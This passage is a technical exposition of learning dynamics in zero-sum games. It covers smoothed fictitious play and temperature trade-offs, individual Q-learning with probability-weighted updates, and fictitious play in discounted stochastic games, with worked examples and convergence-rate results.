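- If shocks do the smoothing, they are independent across rounds and players, and each player's shocks have the same distribution in every round.
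- The temperature is positive and stays fixed.

These conditions allow the two players to use different bonus functions. The proof does assume that both players update their beliefs at the same speed, because otherwise the two cross terms would have different weights and would not cancel. Arslantas and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing different step sizes whose ratio approaches a positive limit. They weight the two players' parts of the Lyapunov function so that the cross terms still cancel.

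The main advantage of smoothed play over the exact rule is that the strategies themselves converge. A smoothed response varies continuously with the belief, so once the beliefs settle, each round's choice probabilities settle at the same point. This is strong convergence in the sense of Swenson and colleagues, although their rule reaches the exact equilibrium and smoothed play does not. Smoothing also removes the long-run correlation between the players' choices. The players randomize independently given the history, so in rock-paper-scissors a third of all rounds end in a tie in the long run, as at equilibrium.

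An opponent who knows the row player's strategy gains little. In the diagonal game at temperature 0.1, the row player plays action 1 with probability 0.359. The opponent then always plays column 2, which limits her expected payoff to 0.641 per round, compared with the game's value of 0.667.

The uniqueness of the quantal response equilibrium also prevents the endless swings in Moon's game, where the row player has an interval of equilibrium strategies. Hofbauer and Hopkins note that noise breaks this kind of indifference. The two rows mirror each other, so the unique quantal response equilibrium gives them equal probability, and the row player's share of row 1 converges to 1/2 at every temperature. At temperature 0.1, the column player chooses the safe column with probability 0.86, whereas at a Nash equilibrium the column player would use only that column.

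A player who wants the exact equilibrium could lower the temperature τ during play. A logit response earns at most τ ln m less than the best response, so if τ goes to zero, the process is a generalised weakened fictitious play, as Leslie and Collins define it, and the beliefs converge to the set of Nash equilibria. This result does not extend to the strategies, because the response becomes steeper as the temperature falls, so ever smaller errors in the beliefs can change it substantially.

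### Unequal temperatures

The argument above also holds when τ₁ and τ₂ differ. Hofbauer and Hopkins let the players use different bonus functions, and a temperature only scales a bonus function. They also show that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number has the same effect as dividing her temperature by that number. Two players who use the same temperature but measure their payoffs in different units are therefore equivalent to players with unequal temperatures, and their play still converges.

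Where it converges to does depend on the temperatures. The equations for the diagonal game, with a temperature for each player, give these limits:

| Row player's temperature | Column player's temperature | p | q | Row player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.522 | 0.362 | 0.683 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.385 | 0.177 | 0.643 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.554 | 0.341 | 0.671 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.359 | 0.314 | 0.665 |

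Each player's temperature mainly affects the other player's strategy. When the column player's temperature is low and the row player's is high, she plays action 1 with probability 0.385, fairly close to 1/3, while he plays it with probability 0.177. At a low temperature, he mixes only if his two actions give him nearly the same expected payoff, which largely determines her strategy. At a high temperature, she would mix almost evenly unless action 1 were clearly worse for her, which requires him to play column 1 rarely. When the temperatures are reversed, he stays near 1/3 and she moves away from it.

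Lowering a player's temperature can raise or reduce her payoff, depending on her opponent's temperature. Against a column player at temperature 0.1, the row player earns 0.665 at temperature 0.1 and 0.643 at temperature 1. Against a column player at temperature 1, she earns 0.671 at temperature 0.1 and 0.683 at temperature 1. The lower temperature reduces her payoff in this case because she plays action 1 more often, which leads him to play column 1 less often.

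Arslantas and colleagues also allow one player to have temperature zero while the other smooths. The beliefs still converge because the gap argument works with a single entropy term, but the player who best-responds exactly still jumps between pure actions.

The two players can therefore differ in temperature, but outside zero-sum games even identical smoothing may not be enough for convergence. Hofbauer and Hopkins extend their theorem to games that become zero-sum after rescaling each player's payoffs by a positive factor and adding amounts that the player cannot influence. This class includes every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed. They also prove a converse for games with an isolated equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. If the nearby quantal response equilibrium is stable for every admissible pair of bonus functions, however small the smoothing, the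 game belongs to this class. If such a game is outside the class, at least one way of smoothing drives the players away from the equilibrium, though another may keep them there. In 2000, Ellison and Fudenberg found many three-by-three games in which stability depends on the smoothing in this way.

### What a low temperature costs

The bias shrinks in proportion to the temperature, but lowering the temperature also makes the responses more sensitive to beliefs. Suppose that the row player in the diagonal game is at the limit and an error raises her belief by 0.01. Her probability of action 1 then rises from 0.36 to 0.43 at temperature 0.1, and from 0.34 to 0.91 at temperature 0.01.

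Near the limit, the continuous path spirals inward. Its distance from the limit shrinks by a factor of e in each unit of rescaled time, whatever the temperature τ, but its circling speed grows like 1/τ. In the diagonal game, one circuit takes about 8.7 units of rescaled time at temperature 1, 0.94 at temperature 0.1 and 0.094 at temperature 0.01. At temperature 0.01, each circuit therefore reduces the distance from the limit by only 9%.

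In continuous time this costs nothing, because the distance shrinks at the same rate however fast the path circles. A player who moves in steps, however, goes straight ahead where the path curves and ends up too far out. If ω is the speed of circling and η the step size, one step multiplies a small distance from the limit by

√((1 − η)² + (ηω)²),

which is below 1 only if η < 2/(1 + ω²). In the diagonal game this allows any step size up to 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1 the step must stay below 0.044, and at temperature 0.01 below 0.00045. Dividing the temperature by ten divides the largest usable step by about a hundred. Players who use steps of 1/t reach these limits after 23 and about 2,200 rounds, and until then small errors grow instead of shrinking.

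So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, prove this trade-off in general. They study a simplified rule without random draws, in which both players know each other's current strategy and each moves a fraction η of the way from her own strategy to her smoothed best response. Their theorem covers games with any number of players whose only equilibrium is fully mixed and has a property they call uniform stability: near the equilibrium, the unsmoothed part of the motion only circles, whatever the bonus functions. Two-player zero-sum games have this property. If W is a constant that depends on the game, any step size up to

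η = τ² / (2(τ² + W²))

makes strategies that start close enough to the quantal response equilibrium converge to it, and the distance shrinks like exp(−ηt/2). The number of rounds needed therefore grows like 1/τ², apart from logarithmic factors, while the remaining bias is proportional to τ. If the players pick the best temperature for a run of T rounds, their distance from being at a Nash equilibrium shrinks like 1/√T. An error half as large takes four times as many rounds.

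Karlin conjectured this rate for exact fictitious play, but the smoothed rule reaches it under more favorable conditions. The players see strategies and not just actions, begin near the limit, and must know the length of the run to choose the temperature. No general result yet gives a rate for smoothed fictitious play with sampled actions and a falling temperature.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, give convergence rates that hold from any starting point, in a harder setting where each player sees only the payoff of the action she took. Each player estimates what each action earns and slowly moves her strategy towards the logit response to those estimates. For a fixed temperature τ and step sizes that shrink like 1/K, the expected gap of the smoothed game after K rounds is at most a constant times 1/K.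 The smoothed gap is at least τ/2 times the squared distance between the strategies and the quantal response equilibrium, so that distance shrinks like 1/√K.

The constant, however, grows exponentially in 1/τ. With payoffs of at most 1 in absolute value and two actions, the logit formula at temperature 0.1 guarantees each action a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In the worst case a player would try an action once in 485 million rounds, leaving her estimate of its payoff out of date most of the time. The proof then requires her strategy to change more than 10²⁸ times more slowly than her payoff estimates. The smoothing bias of up to 2τ ln m also persists however many rounds are played, and it appeared in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Reaching a Nash equilibrium to within ε therefore requires a temperature proportional to ε, and the bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially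 in 1/ε.

Chen and colleagues fix this by having each player mix the logit response with a small share of uniformly random play, equal to the temperature. With two actions and a temperature of 0.1, every action has a probability of at least 0.05. The number of rounds needed is then proportional to ε⁻⁸, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error still takes 256 times as many rounds, so the result matters mainly because the growth is no longer exponential.

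Players with much more information can do far better with the same entropy bonus. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) studies networks of players whose payoffs sum to zero and proves that a one-round game of this kind has a unique quantal response equilibrium at every positive temperature. All players know the payoffs and see each other's current strategies. They use a different rule, which updates each strategy with the latest payoff estimates and then corrects it with the opponents' new strategies. With the temperature set in proportion to the target error ε, they need about 1/ε updates.

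## Individual Q-learning from a player's own payoffs

To use smoothed fictitious play, a player has to know her payoff matrix and see the opponent's actions. In *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005), Leslie and Collins drop both requirements. Their player knows her own actions and sees the payoff she receives after each round. The payoffs look to her like random draws, so she need not know that she has an opponent.

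Their rule is a form of Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate, written Q, of what each action earns and corrects it as payoffs come in. With a fixed temperature τ and a step size α, a round goes as follows:

- The player computes the logit response to her estimates, which gives action i the probability xᵢ.
- She draws an action from these probabilities and receives a payoff r.
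- If she played action i, she changes Qᵢ to Qᵢ + (α/xᵢ)(r − Qᵢ) and leaves her other estimates alone.

Unusually, the update divides by xᵢ. A player rarely tries a low-probability action, so each trial has to count for more. Leslie's 2004 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning in games*, credits the idea to a 1998 book by Fudenberg and Levine.

### One update

Suppose the row player in the diagonal game estimates 0.2 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, with a temperature of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01. The odds of action 1 to action 2 are e² to 1, so she plays action 1 with probability 0.881 and action 2 with probability 0.119. Her effective step is 0.01/0.881 ≈ 0.011 if she plays action 1 and 0.01/0.119 ≈ 0.084 if she plays action 2.

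If both players play action 2, the row player earns 1. Her estimate for action 2 rises from 0 to 0.084, and its probability doubles from 0.119 to 0.238. If both play action 1, she earns 2, but her estimate for action 1 rises only from 0.2 to 0.220, and its probability rises from 0.881 to 0.901.

The large steps make up for the rare trials. If the column player mixes evenly, her two actions earn 1 and 0.5 on average, and her estimates change as follows:

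| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expected payoff | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Effective step | 0.011 | 0.084 |
| Average change per round | 0.0080 | 0.0050 |
| Average change per round without the division | 0.0070 | 0.0006 |

With the division, each estimate moves on average 1% of the way toward its expected payoff in each round. Without it, the estimate for action 1 moves 0.88% of the way and the estimate for action 2 only 0.12%.

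### Why the rule tracks smoothed fictitious play

Let y be the column player's strategy in the current round. The row player changes Qᵢ only if she plays action i, so its average change is

xᵢ × (α/xᵢ) × ((Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ) = α((Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ).

The probability cancels, so Qᵢ changes on average by α((Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ). Under smoothed fictitious play, she would instead hold a belief w and move it towards the opponent's latest action with step size α. Her expected payoff from action i, (Aw)ᵢ, would then change on average by α((Ay)ᵢ − (Aw)ᵢ), the same formula with (Aw)ᵢ in place of Qᵢ. In both cases she plays the logit response to her current payoff estimates, Q or Aw.

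The two rules differ in their noise. A player who sees the opponent's action can update every expected payoff after every round. In the example, the player who sees only her own payoffs updates action 2 about once every eight rounds, with a step eight times as large. Her estimate moves by the same amount on average, but the average squared step is about eight times as large.

Her estimates may also not match any belief about the column player's play. In the diagonal game, a belief that the column player plays action 1 with probability q implies payoffs of 2q and 1 − q, so consistent estimates satisfy Q₁/2 + Q₂ = 1. For the estimates 0.2 and 0, this sum is 0.1. The expected payoffs satisfy the equation whatever the column player does, so on average the shortfall shrinks by 1% per round, from 0.9 to 0.009 in about 460 rounds.

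Leslie's convergence proof follows the same lines. In continuous time, the estimates follow the equation

Q′ = Ay − Q,

where y is the column player's smoothed response to his own estimates, and his estimates follow the matching equation. If both players start with estimates that fit some belief, these equations give exactly the path of smoothed fictitious play, which converges in zero-sum games. From any other start, the part of the estimates that fits no belief decays like e⁻ˢ, where s is rescaled time. Leslie shows that such a small and shrinking disturbance cannot change the limit. Stochastic approximation then carries the result over to play in rounds.

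Arslantas and colleagues combine the two steps in a single Lyapunov function, which is the sum of the smoothed duality gap and the distance between each player's estimates and the payoffs implied by the opponent's average play. They prove that this distance goes to zero.

### The theorem and its limit

Leslie and Collins proved that if both players use the rule in a two-player zero-sum game, their strategies converge with probability one to the game's unique quantal response equilibrium. The result requires the following:

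- Each player's temperature is positive and stays fixed.
- Both players use the same sequence of step sizes α, which meets the same conditions as for smoothed fictitious play.
- The estimates stay bounded.

The limit is the same as for smoothed fictitious play with the same temperatures. In the diagonal game at temperature 0.1, the row player's estimates converge to the payoffs of her two actions at that limit, 0.628 and 0.686. The strategies converge too, because they are smooth functions of the estimates.

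Leslie and Collins point out that players who choose from estimated values cannot in general play a Nash equilibrium. The same paper proves convergence for two players who always receive identical payoffs, and also studies players who learn on different timescales.

The condition that the estimates stay bounded is needed because dividing by an action's probability can make the effective step larger than 1. Suppose the row player's estimates are 0.5 and 0 for actions 1 and 2, again with a temperature of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01. She plays action 2 with probability 0.0067, so its effective step is 1.49. If she then earns 1 from action 2, her estimate for it jumps from 0 to 1.49, although its payoff is never more than 1.

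Leslie reports no such trouble in practice, but he also suggests keeping the step size at or below the smallest probability that either player gives to any action. Two independent players could not do this, because neither knows the other's probabilities. In the version by Arslantas and colleagues, a player needs only her own probabilities, because she caps α/xᵢ at 1. Each new estimate is then a weighted average of the old one and a payoff, so the estimates stay bounded, which keeps every probability above some positive number. Once α falls below that number, the cap has no effect, so the limit is unchanged.

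### Q-learning without the division

In the original form of Q-learning, which Watkins introduced, the step size is α for every action. The average change in Qᵢ is then

αxᵢ((Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ),

so a player corrects her estimates of likely actions faster. The quantal response equilibrium is still the only resting point. Every xᵢ is positive, so the average change is zero only if each estimate equals the expected payoff.

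The path to it can be very different, because the level of the estimates now matters. A player with the estimates 0.2 and 0 plays exactly like one with the estimates 1.2 and 1, since only the difference enters the logit formula. Suppose the column player plays the Nash equilibrium strategy, so that both actions earn 2/3. With the division, both players' differences shrink on average by 0.2α. Without it, the first player's difference grows on average by 0.33α and the second player's shrinks by 0.43α. The first player has underestimated both actions, and her estimate for the one she plays more often rises faster, which makes her play it even more.

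Much of the literature has overlooked this distinction. In 2003, Tuyls and colleagues derived an equation for the strategies of players who use Q-learning, which in the notation used here is

xᵢ′ = (xᵢ/τ)[(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy] − xᵢ[ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ].

The first term is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of a population grows if the type does better than average. The second term pushes the strategy towards an even mix. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, explain that the derivation tacitly assumes that players update all their estimates in every round. The equation therefore describes the rule with the division. Inserting Q′ = Ay − Q into the logit formula confirms this, because it gives exactly the same equation.

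Kaisers and Tuyls noticed the mismatch in 2010. They changed the algorithm to fit the equation and called the result frequency-adjusted Q-learning. Its effective step is α·min(β/xᵢ, 1), where β is a constant below 1, so estimates are corrected at the same average speed only for actions with probability at least β. Under the cap of Arslantas and colleagues, this threshold is α, which shrinks to zero. Goll and colleagues cite several later papers that use the 2003 equation for ordinary Q-learning without mentioning the problem. A recent survey, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), states that the equation is exact only for the adjusted rule.

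For the rule with the division, the equation gives a short proof of convergence. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, measure how far the players are from the quantal response equilibrium (x̂, ŷ) by the relative entropy

D(x̂, x) = Σᵢ x̂ᵢ ln(x̂ᵢ/xᵢ),

which is zero if x = x̂ and positive otherwise. When they add up the changes for the two players, the term (x̂ − x)ᵀA(ŷ − y) appears once with each sign and cancels, because the game is zero-sum. If both players have the same temperature, what remains, in rescaled time, is

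(D(x̂, x) + D(ŷ, y))′ = −[D(x̂, x) + D(x, x̂) + D(ŷ, y) + D(y, ŷ)].

The total distance therefore falls at least as fast as e⁻ˢ. Leonardos and colleagues prove exponential convergence for any positive temperatures in networks of players whose weighted payoffs sum to zero. Their proof holds even when the estimates do not fit a belief, because the equation involves only the strategies.

When each player has two actions, convergence doesn't require the zero-sum assumption. Let z be the log-odds of the row player's two actions, so that z′ is the payoff difference divided by τ, minus z. The payoff difference depends only on the other player's odds, so every area in the plane of the two players' log-odds shrinks like e⁻²ˢ, which rules out permanent cycles. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) uses this argument to show that play always settles at every positive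 temperature.

None of these proofs covers Q-learning without the division. Linearising its equations in the diagonal game shows that play starting near the quantal response equilibrium converges to it at every temperature, but does not establish convergence from distant starting points or in other games. Outside zero-sum games, the two rules can behave very differently. Goll and colleagues studied ordinary Q-learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players can appear for a long time to have learned to cooperate before cooperation breaks down.

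They also included a discount factor γ, which adds γ times the player's highest estimate to every payoff. With the division, this raises all estimates at the same average speed and cancels out of the logit formula. Without it, the added amount goes mostly to the more likely action, and at high values of γ the players' strategies keep oscillating. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, so this is not a counterexample for zero-sum games, but it shows that results about the 2003 equation may not hold for ordinary Q-learning.

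### A slowly moving strategy

Ordinary Q-learning updates do lead to the quantal response equilibrium in zero-sum games if the players also change their strategies slowly. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, proved this for a player who stores a strategy x as well as her estimates. In each round she

- moves x a fraction β of the way towards the logit response to her estimates;
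- draws an action from x;
- moves the estimate for that action a fraction α of the way towards the payoff she received.

Suppose a player has payoff estimates of 0.2 and 0 for her two actions and a temperature of 0.1, and she currently plays each action with probability 0.5. Her logit response is to play action 1 with probability 0.881. With β = 0.001, her probability of action 1 rises only to 0.5004, whereas under individual Q-learning she would move to the logit response at once.

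The division is unnecessary here because the strategies hardly change while the players learn the payoffs. An estimate for a rarely played action still takes longer to become accurate, but it has time to do so. Leslie and Collins use two-timescale learning, in which the ratio β/α shrinks to zero, so that the strategies eventually become almost constant on the timescale of the estimates. In Leslie's simulations of rock-paper-scissors, strategies cycled if they moved on the same timescale as the estimates and converged if they moved on a slower one.

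### How many rounds payoff-based learning takes

Neither theorem of Leslie and Collins bounds how long convergence takes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the first such bound for the version with a slowly moving strategy in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*. They note that individual Q-learning is harder to analyse because its effective steps are random and a player's strategy can change abruptly, as when one payoff doubled the probability of action 2 in the example above.

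They also simplified the step sizes. Instead of letting β/α shrink to zero, they hold it at a small constant c that depends on the temperature and the number of actions. If the steps shrink like 1/K, the expected duality gap after K rounds is at most

(a constant)/K + 2τ ln m,

where m is the larger number of actions and no payoff exceeds 1 in absolute value. To bring the first term below ε, the players need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε doubles the number of rounds. The bound applies to the strategies in the last round and not to averages over the run.

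Here ε measures only the part of the gap that learning can remove. The second term is the smoothing bias, which is 0.139 with two actions and a temperature of 0.1. A player who learns until ε is 0.01 is therefore guaranteed a gap of at most 0.149.

Chen and colleagues' later bound on the smoothed gap has no such term, because that gap is zero at the quantal response equilibrium. The count of 1/ε is therefore the count needed to come close to that equilibrium at a given temperature.

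The proof tracks the smoothed gap and the squared error of the estimates together. Each round, the gap shrinks by a fraction proportional to β but grows if the estimates are wrong. The error shrinks by a fraction proportional to α times the smallest probability of any action, but grows as the strategies move. If β is small enough relative to α, the two shrink together. The estimates stay bounded because the step size α is below 1, which makes each estimate a weighted average of its starting value and past payoffs.

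The error shrinks only as fast as the smallest action probability allows, so the constant in front of 1/K grows exponentially as the temperature falls. Chen and colleagues therefore need some uniformly random play, and on the order of ε⁻⁸ rounds, to approach a Nash equilibrium.

They cite a result that, in a broad class of games with smooth payoffs, the error of payoff-based learning cannot in general shrink faster than 1/√K. They attribute their faster rate to the structure of matrix games. In these games, an action's expected payoff is linear in the opponent's strategy, so a player can estimate it directly from a running average of her own payoffs.

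Payoff-based rules of a different type need fewer rounds to reach a Nash equilibrium. In online mirror descent, a player shifts her current strategy towards actions with higher estimated payoffs instead of towards a best response. Chen and colleagues list bounds for such rules that have improved since 2023 from ε⁻⁸ to ε⁻⁵ and then ε⁻⁴. If the constants were equal, reducing the error tenfold would take 10,000 times as many rounds under the best of these bounds and 100 million times as many under Chen and colleagues' own bound. They think theirs is probably not the best possible for rules based on smoothed best responses.

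## Fictitious play in stochastic games

In a matrix game, players face the same payoff matrix in every round, whatever they did before. Lloyd Shapley dropped this assumption in 1953, when he introduced stochastic games, also known as Markov games. A stochastic game moves between states, each with its own payoff matrix, and the players' actions affect both their current payoffs and the next state. Fictitious play can still converge in zero-sum stochastic games with discounted payoffs, but each player also has to learn the value of each state.

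### States, discounting and Shapley's value iteration

If the row player chooses i and the column player chooses j in state s, the column player pays the row player rₛ(i, j), and the game moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, i, j). The row player maximises and the column player minimises the expected sum of all payments, where a payment k rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵏ and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The discount factor can stand for impatience or for the probability that the game continues after each round, in which case a game with γ = 1/2 lasts two rounds on average.

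A small example with γ = 1/2 has two states:

- State 1 is the diagonal game with payoffs 2 and 1. If both choose action 1, the game moves to state 2. After any other pair it stays in state 1.
- In state 2, the row player loses 3 if the choices match and nothing otherwise. The game then returns to state 1.

A stationary strategy assigns each state a mixed strategy, which the player uses whenever the game is in that state. Shapley proved that every state s of a discounted zero-sum stochastic game has a value v(s), and that both players have stationary strategies that guarantee it. A game may have several stationary equilibria, but they all give the same values.

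The values turn each state into an ordinary matrix game. Its payoffs are

Qₛ(i, j) = rₛ(i, j) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the auxiliary stage game at s, a one-round game whose payoffs include the expected future. The table of all these payoffs, for every state and pair of actions, is the Q-function.

Computing Q requires the values, and the values are themselves the values of the auxiliary games. Shapley's value iteration solves this circular problem by repetition. It starts from any guess for v, computes the auxiliary games, takes their values as the new guess, and starts again. Ozdaglar and colleagues explain this as backward induction. Starting from zero, the first step gives the value of a game that ends after one round, the next step gives that of a game that ends after two, and so on. In the example:

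| Step | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.667 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.812 | −1.167 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.909 | −1.094 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.954 | −1.046 | 0.046 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The iteration converges because the value of a matrix game never changes by more than the largest change in any of its entries. If every guess is within e of the true value, every auxiliary payoff is within γe of its true value, and so is every new guess. Here each step at least halves the largest error.

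At the limit, the auxiliary game in state 1 has a payoff of 1.5 for either match and 0.5 otherwise, so both players mix evenly. In the diagonal game on its own, they would choose action 1 only a third of the time. A match on action 1 still gives the row player an immediate payoff of 2, but it takes her to a state worth 2 less to her. At γ = 1/2, this lowers the value of that match by 1, which makes the two matches equally good.

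### Why the matrix-game theorems do not apply directly

If the players knew Q, each state would be a fixed zero-sum matrix game that they revisit from time to time, and Robinson's theorem would apply to each state separately. But they have to estimate Q while they play, which causes two problems.

Whenever a player revises her estimate of a state's value, the payoffs change in the auxiliary games of all states that lead to it, and the equilibria of those games may change too. Fictitious play averages over all past rounds, including rounds in which the opponent was responding to different payoffs.

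The estimates also need not sum to zero. Each player estimates her future payoff by assuming that she will best-respond to her belief about her opponent. If both are too optimistic, the estimates sum to more than zero. The auxiliary game is then not zero-sum, and in such games fictitious play can cycle forever, as in Shapley's three-by-three example.

### The rule of Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar

Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, found a rule that solves both problems without any coordination between the players. For each state s, the row player keeps a belief yₛ about the column player's strategy there and a matrix Q¹ₛ of estimated payoffs. The column player keeps a belief xₛ about her strategy and a matrix Q²ₛ of his own payoffs, so at equilibrium Q² is −Q¹. When the game is in state s for the cth time, the row player does the following:

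- She chooses a row with the largest entry of Q¹ₛyₛ, breaking ties in any way.
- She sees the column j that her opponent chose and updates her belief: yₛ ← yₛ + α(eⱼ − yₛ).
- She updates her estimate for every pair of actions in this state:

Q¹ₛ(i, j) ← Q¹ₛ(i, j) + β[rₛ(i, j) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) v¹(s′) − Q¹ₛ(i, j)].

Here v¹(s′) is the largest entry of Q¹ₛ′yₛ′, the best she thinks she can do in state s′. The column player follows the same steps with his own payoffs. The step sizes α and β depend on c, the number of visits to the state, and both players update only the state the game is in.

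The first two lines are fictitious play in the current auxiliary game. The third resembles a step of value iteration, except that the player moves only a fraction β of the way and uses the expected payoff from her best response to her belief instead of the value of the auxiliary game. She therefore never has to solve a game. She needs to know her own payoffs and the probabilities of moving between states, but not that the game is zero-sum.

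β must shrink enough faster than α that β/α goes to zero. This is two-timescale learning again, but here the payoff estimates change slowly, so they are nearly constant while a player learns how her opponent plays. Sayin and colleagues used α = 1/(1 + c)^0.51 and β = 1/(1 + c) in their simulation. After 100 visits the payoff estimates move about a tenth as fast as the beliefs, and after 10,000 visits about a ninetieth as fast.

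One round in the two-state example shows how the payoff estimates stop summing to zero. Suppose the game is in state 1, both players believe the other mixes evenly in both states, and their payoff estimates equal the immediate payoffs. Let α be 0.2 and β be 0.1. The row player expects 1 from action 1 and 0.5 from action 2, so she plays action 1. The column player expects to pay 1 with action 1 and 0.5 with action 2, so he plays action 2, and the payoff is 0. She then lowers her probability that he plays action 1 from 0.5 to 0.4, and he raises his probability that she plays action 1 from 0.5 to 0.6.

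When they update their payoff estimates, she counts state 1 as worth 1 to her, and he counts it as worth −0.5 to him. These add up to 0.5, which is exactly the duality gap when both players mix evenly in the diagonal game. About state 2 they agree, at −1.5 and 1.5. The new estimates for state 1 are:

| Pair of actions | Her estimate | His estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both action 1 | 1.925 | −1.925 | 0 |
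| She 1, he 2 | 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.025 |
| She 2, he 1 | 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.025 |
| Both action 2 | 1.05 | −1.025 | 0.025 |

Three of the four sums have risen above zero, although all the payments and the initial estimates summed to zero. Sayin and colleagues point out that this would not happen if each player valued a state at xᵀQy, the payoff when both players follow the believed strategies. In the example, she would then value state 1 at 0.75 and he would value it at −0.75. But each player would have to keep a belief about their own strategy and plan as if they would follow it instead of best-responding, which Sayin and colleagues do not consider natural.

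### The proof in three steps

**The payoff estimates become nearly constant on the timescale of the beliefs.** Sayin and colleagues write each change in Q as α × (β/α) × (a bounded amount), where β/α goes to zero. The states affect one another only through Q, so the beliefs in each state can be studied separately. A stochastic approximation theorem by Benaïm and colleagues then implies that these beliefs approximately follow the best-response dynamics in a game with constant payoff matrices Q¹ and Q².

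**A Lyapunov function bounds the players' optimism.** Let M = v¹ + v² be the sum of the highest payoffs the two players think they can get in a given state, let S = Q¹ + Q², and let ‖S‖ be the largest absolute entry of S. In continuous time

M′ = b₁ᵀSb₂ − M ≤ ‖S‖ − M,

where b₁ and b₂ are the current best responses. If S is zero, M is the duality gap and shrinks to zero, as in a matrix game. Otherwise M falls whenever it is above ‖S‖. It may only approach ‖S‖ without ever reaching it, so Sayin and colleagues use a slightly higher threshold. Their Lyapunov function is

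V = max(0, M − λ‖S‖),

where λ is any number between 1 and 1/γ. V falls whenever it is positive and stays at zero once it gets there, so in the long run M is at most λ‖S‖ plus an error that vanishes. M also cannot be far below zero, because each player's best response does at least as well as the strategy the opponent expects. This gives M ≥ xᵀSy ≥ −‖S‖.

On its own, this bound does not imply that the players are near equilibrium, and it is useful only if S becomes small. In Shapley's three-by-three game, the entries of S are 0 and 1, and M approaches 1, so the bound holds even though play cycles forever.

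**The discount factor shrinks the sum.** Adding the two players' updates of Q gives

S(i, j) ← S(i, j) + β[γ Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) M(s′) − S(i, j)].

The immediate payoffs cancel because they sum to zero, so each entry of S moves towards γ times an average of M. By the previous step, M is at most λ times the largest entry of S in any state. The target is therefore at most γλ times the current largest entry, and γλ is below 1. With γ = 1/2 and λ = 1.1, for example, the target is at most 55% of the largest entry. Once the players have visited every state often enough, all entries are below a smaller bound, and the same argument then applies to that bound. So S goes to zero in every state, and M does too.

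The players' valuations now agree with the true values of the auxiliary games, because v¹ exceeds the value of the game Q¹ by at most M + ‖S‖. The third line of the rule is now value iteration with small steps and a vanishing error, so Q converges to its equilibrium values. The beliefs in each state then approach the equilibria of that state's auxiliary game. As in a matrix game, only the beliefs converge, and the players still choose a single action with certainty in each round.

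Sayin and colleagues state the theorem as convergence to some stationary equilibrium, but the proof only shows that the distance to the set of equilibria goes to zero. The stronger statement is false in general. If there is only one state, future payoffs add the same amount to the value of every action and don't affect anyone's choice, so with α = 1/c the rule is ordinary fictitious play. Moon's game is then a counterexample, because the row player's frequencies keep swinging across an interval of equilibrium strategies.

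The theorem gives no rate, but a simple case shows how slow the last step can be. Suppose the beliefs are already at equilibrium and the row player overestimates every payoff in every state by the same amount k. She overestimates the value of every state by k, so each update moves her estimates towards an error of γk. If β = 1/c, the error after c visits to each state shrinks like c^(−(1−γ)). Each further halving of the error multiplies the number of visits by about 4 at γ = 0.5, 32 at γ = 0.8 and 2¹⁰⁰ at γ = 0.99. The first halving at γ = 0.99 takes about 7 × 10²⁹ visits to each state. With β = 1/c^0.8, which the theorem allows as long as α shrinks even more slowly, the same halving takes about 700,000 visits.

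### What each condition prevents

The proof requires the players to visit every state infinitely often, because a wrong belief about a state can keep them away from it. In the two-state example, suppose the row player believes state 2 is worth −10 to her, and her estimates for state 1 already reflect this. She then values a match on action 1 at 2 − 5 = −3 and always plays action 2. The column player learns this and always answers with action 1. She earns nothing each round, and the game never reaches state 2, where she could find out its value is only −1. Playing action 1 against him would be worth 1.5 to her if both then played the equilibrium strategies. Sayin and Cetiner (2022), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, describe this kind of outcome as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the players' beliefs match what they observe but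 may be wrong about what would happen if they played differently.

The condition holds if the game can reach any state from any other within a finite number of rounds whatever the players do. Ozdaglar and colleagues show that the existence of some sequence of actions leading from each state to every other, as in the example, is not enough, because the players may never choose that sequence. It is enough if the players sometimes take random actions.

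The step sizes α and β must each go to zero and have an infinite sum, for the same reasons as in a matrix game. The ratio β/α must also go to zero, so that the players can learn each auxiliary game before it changes. If the payoffs changed as fast as the beliefs, the continuous-time approximation would not be fictitious play in a fixed game, and neither M′ nor the bound on M would follow. Sayin and colleagues mention Hyper-Q, a similar rule proposed by Gerald Tesauro in 2003 that updates everything on one timescale and has no convergence guarantee for any class of stochastic games.

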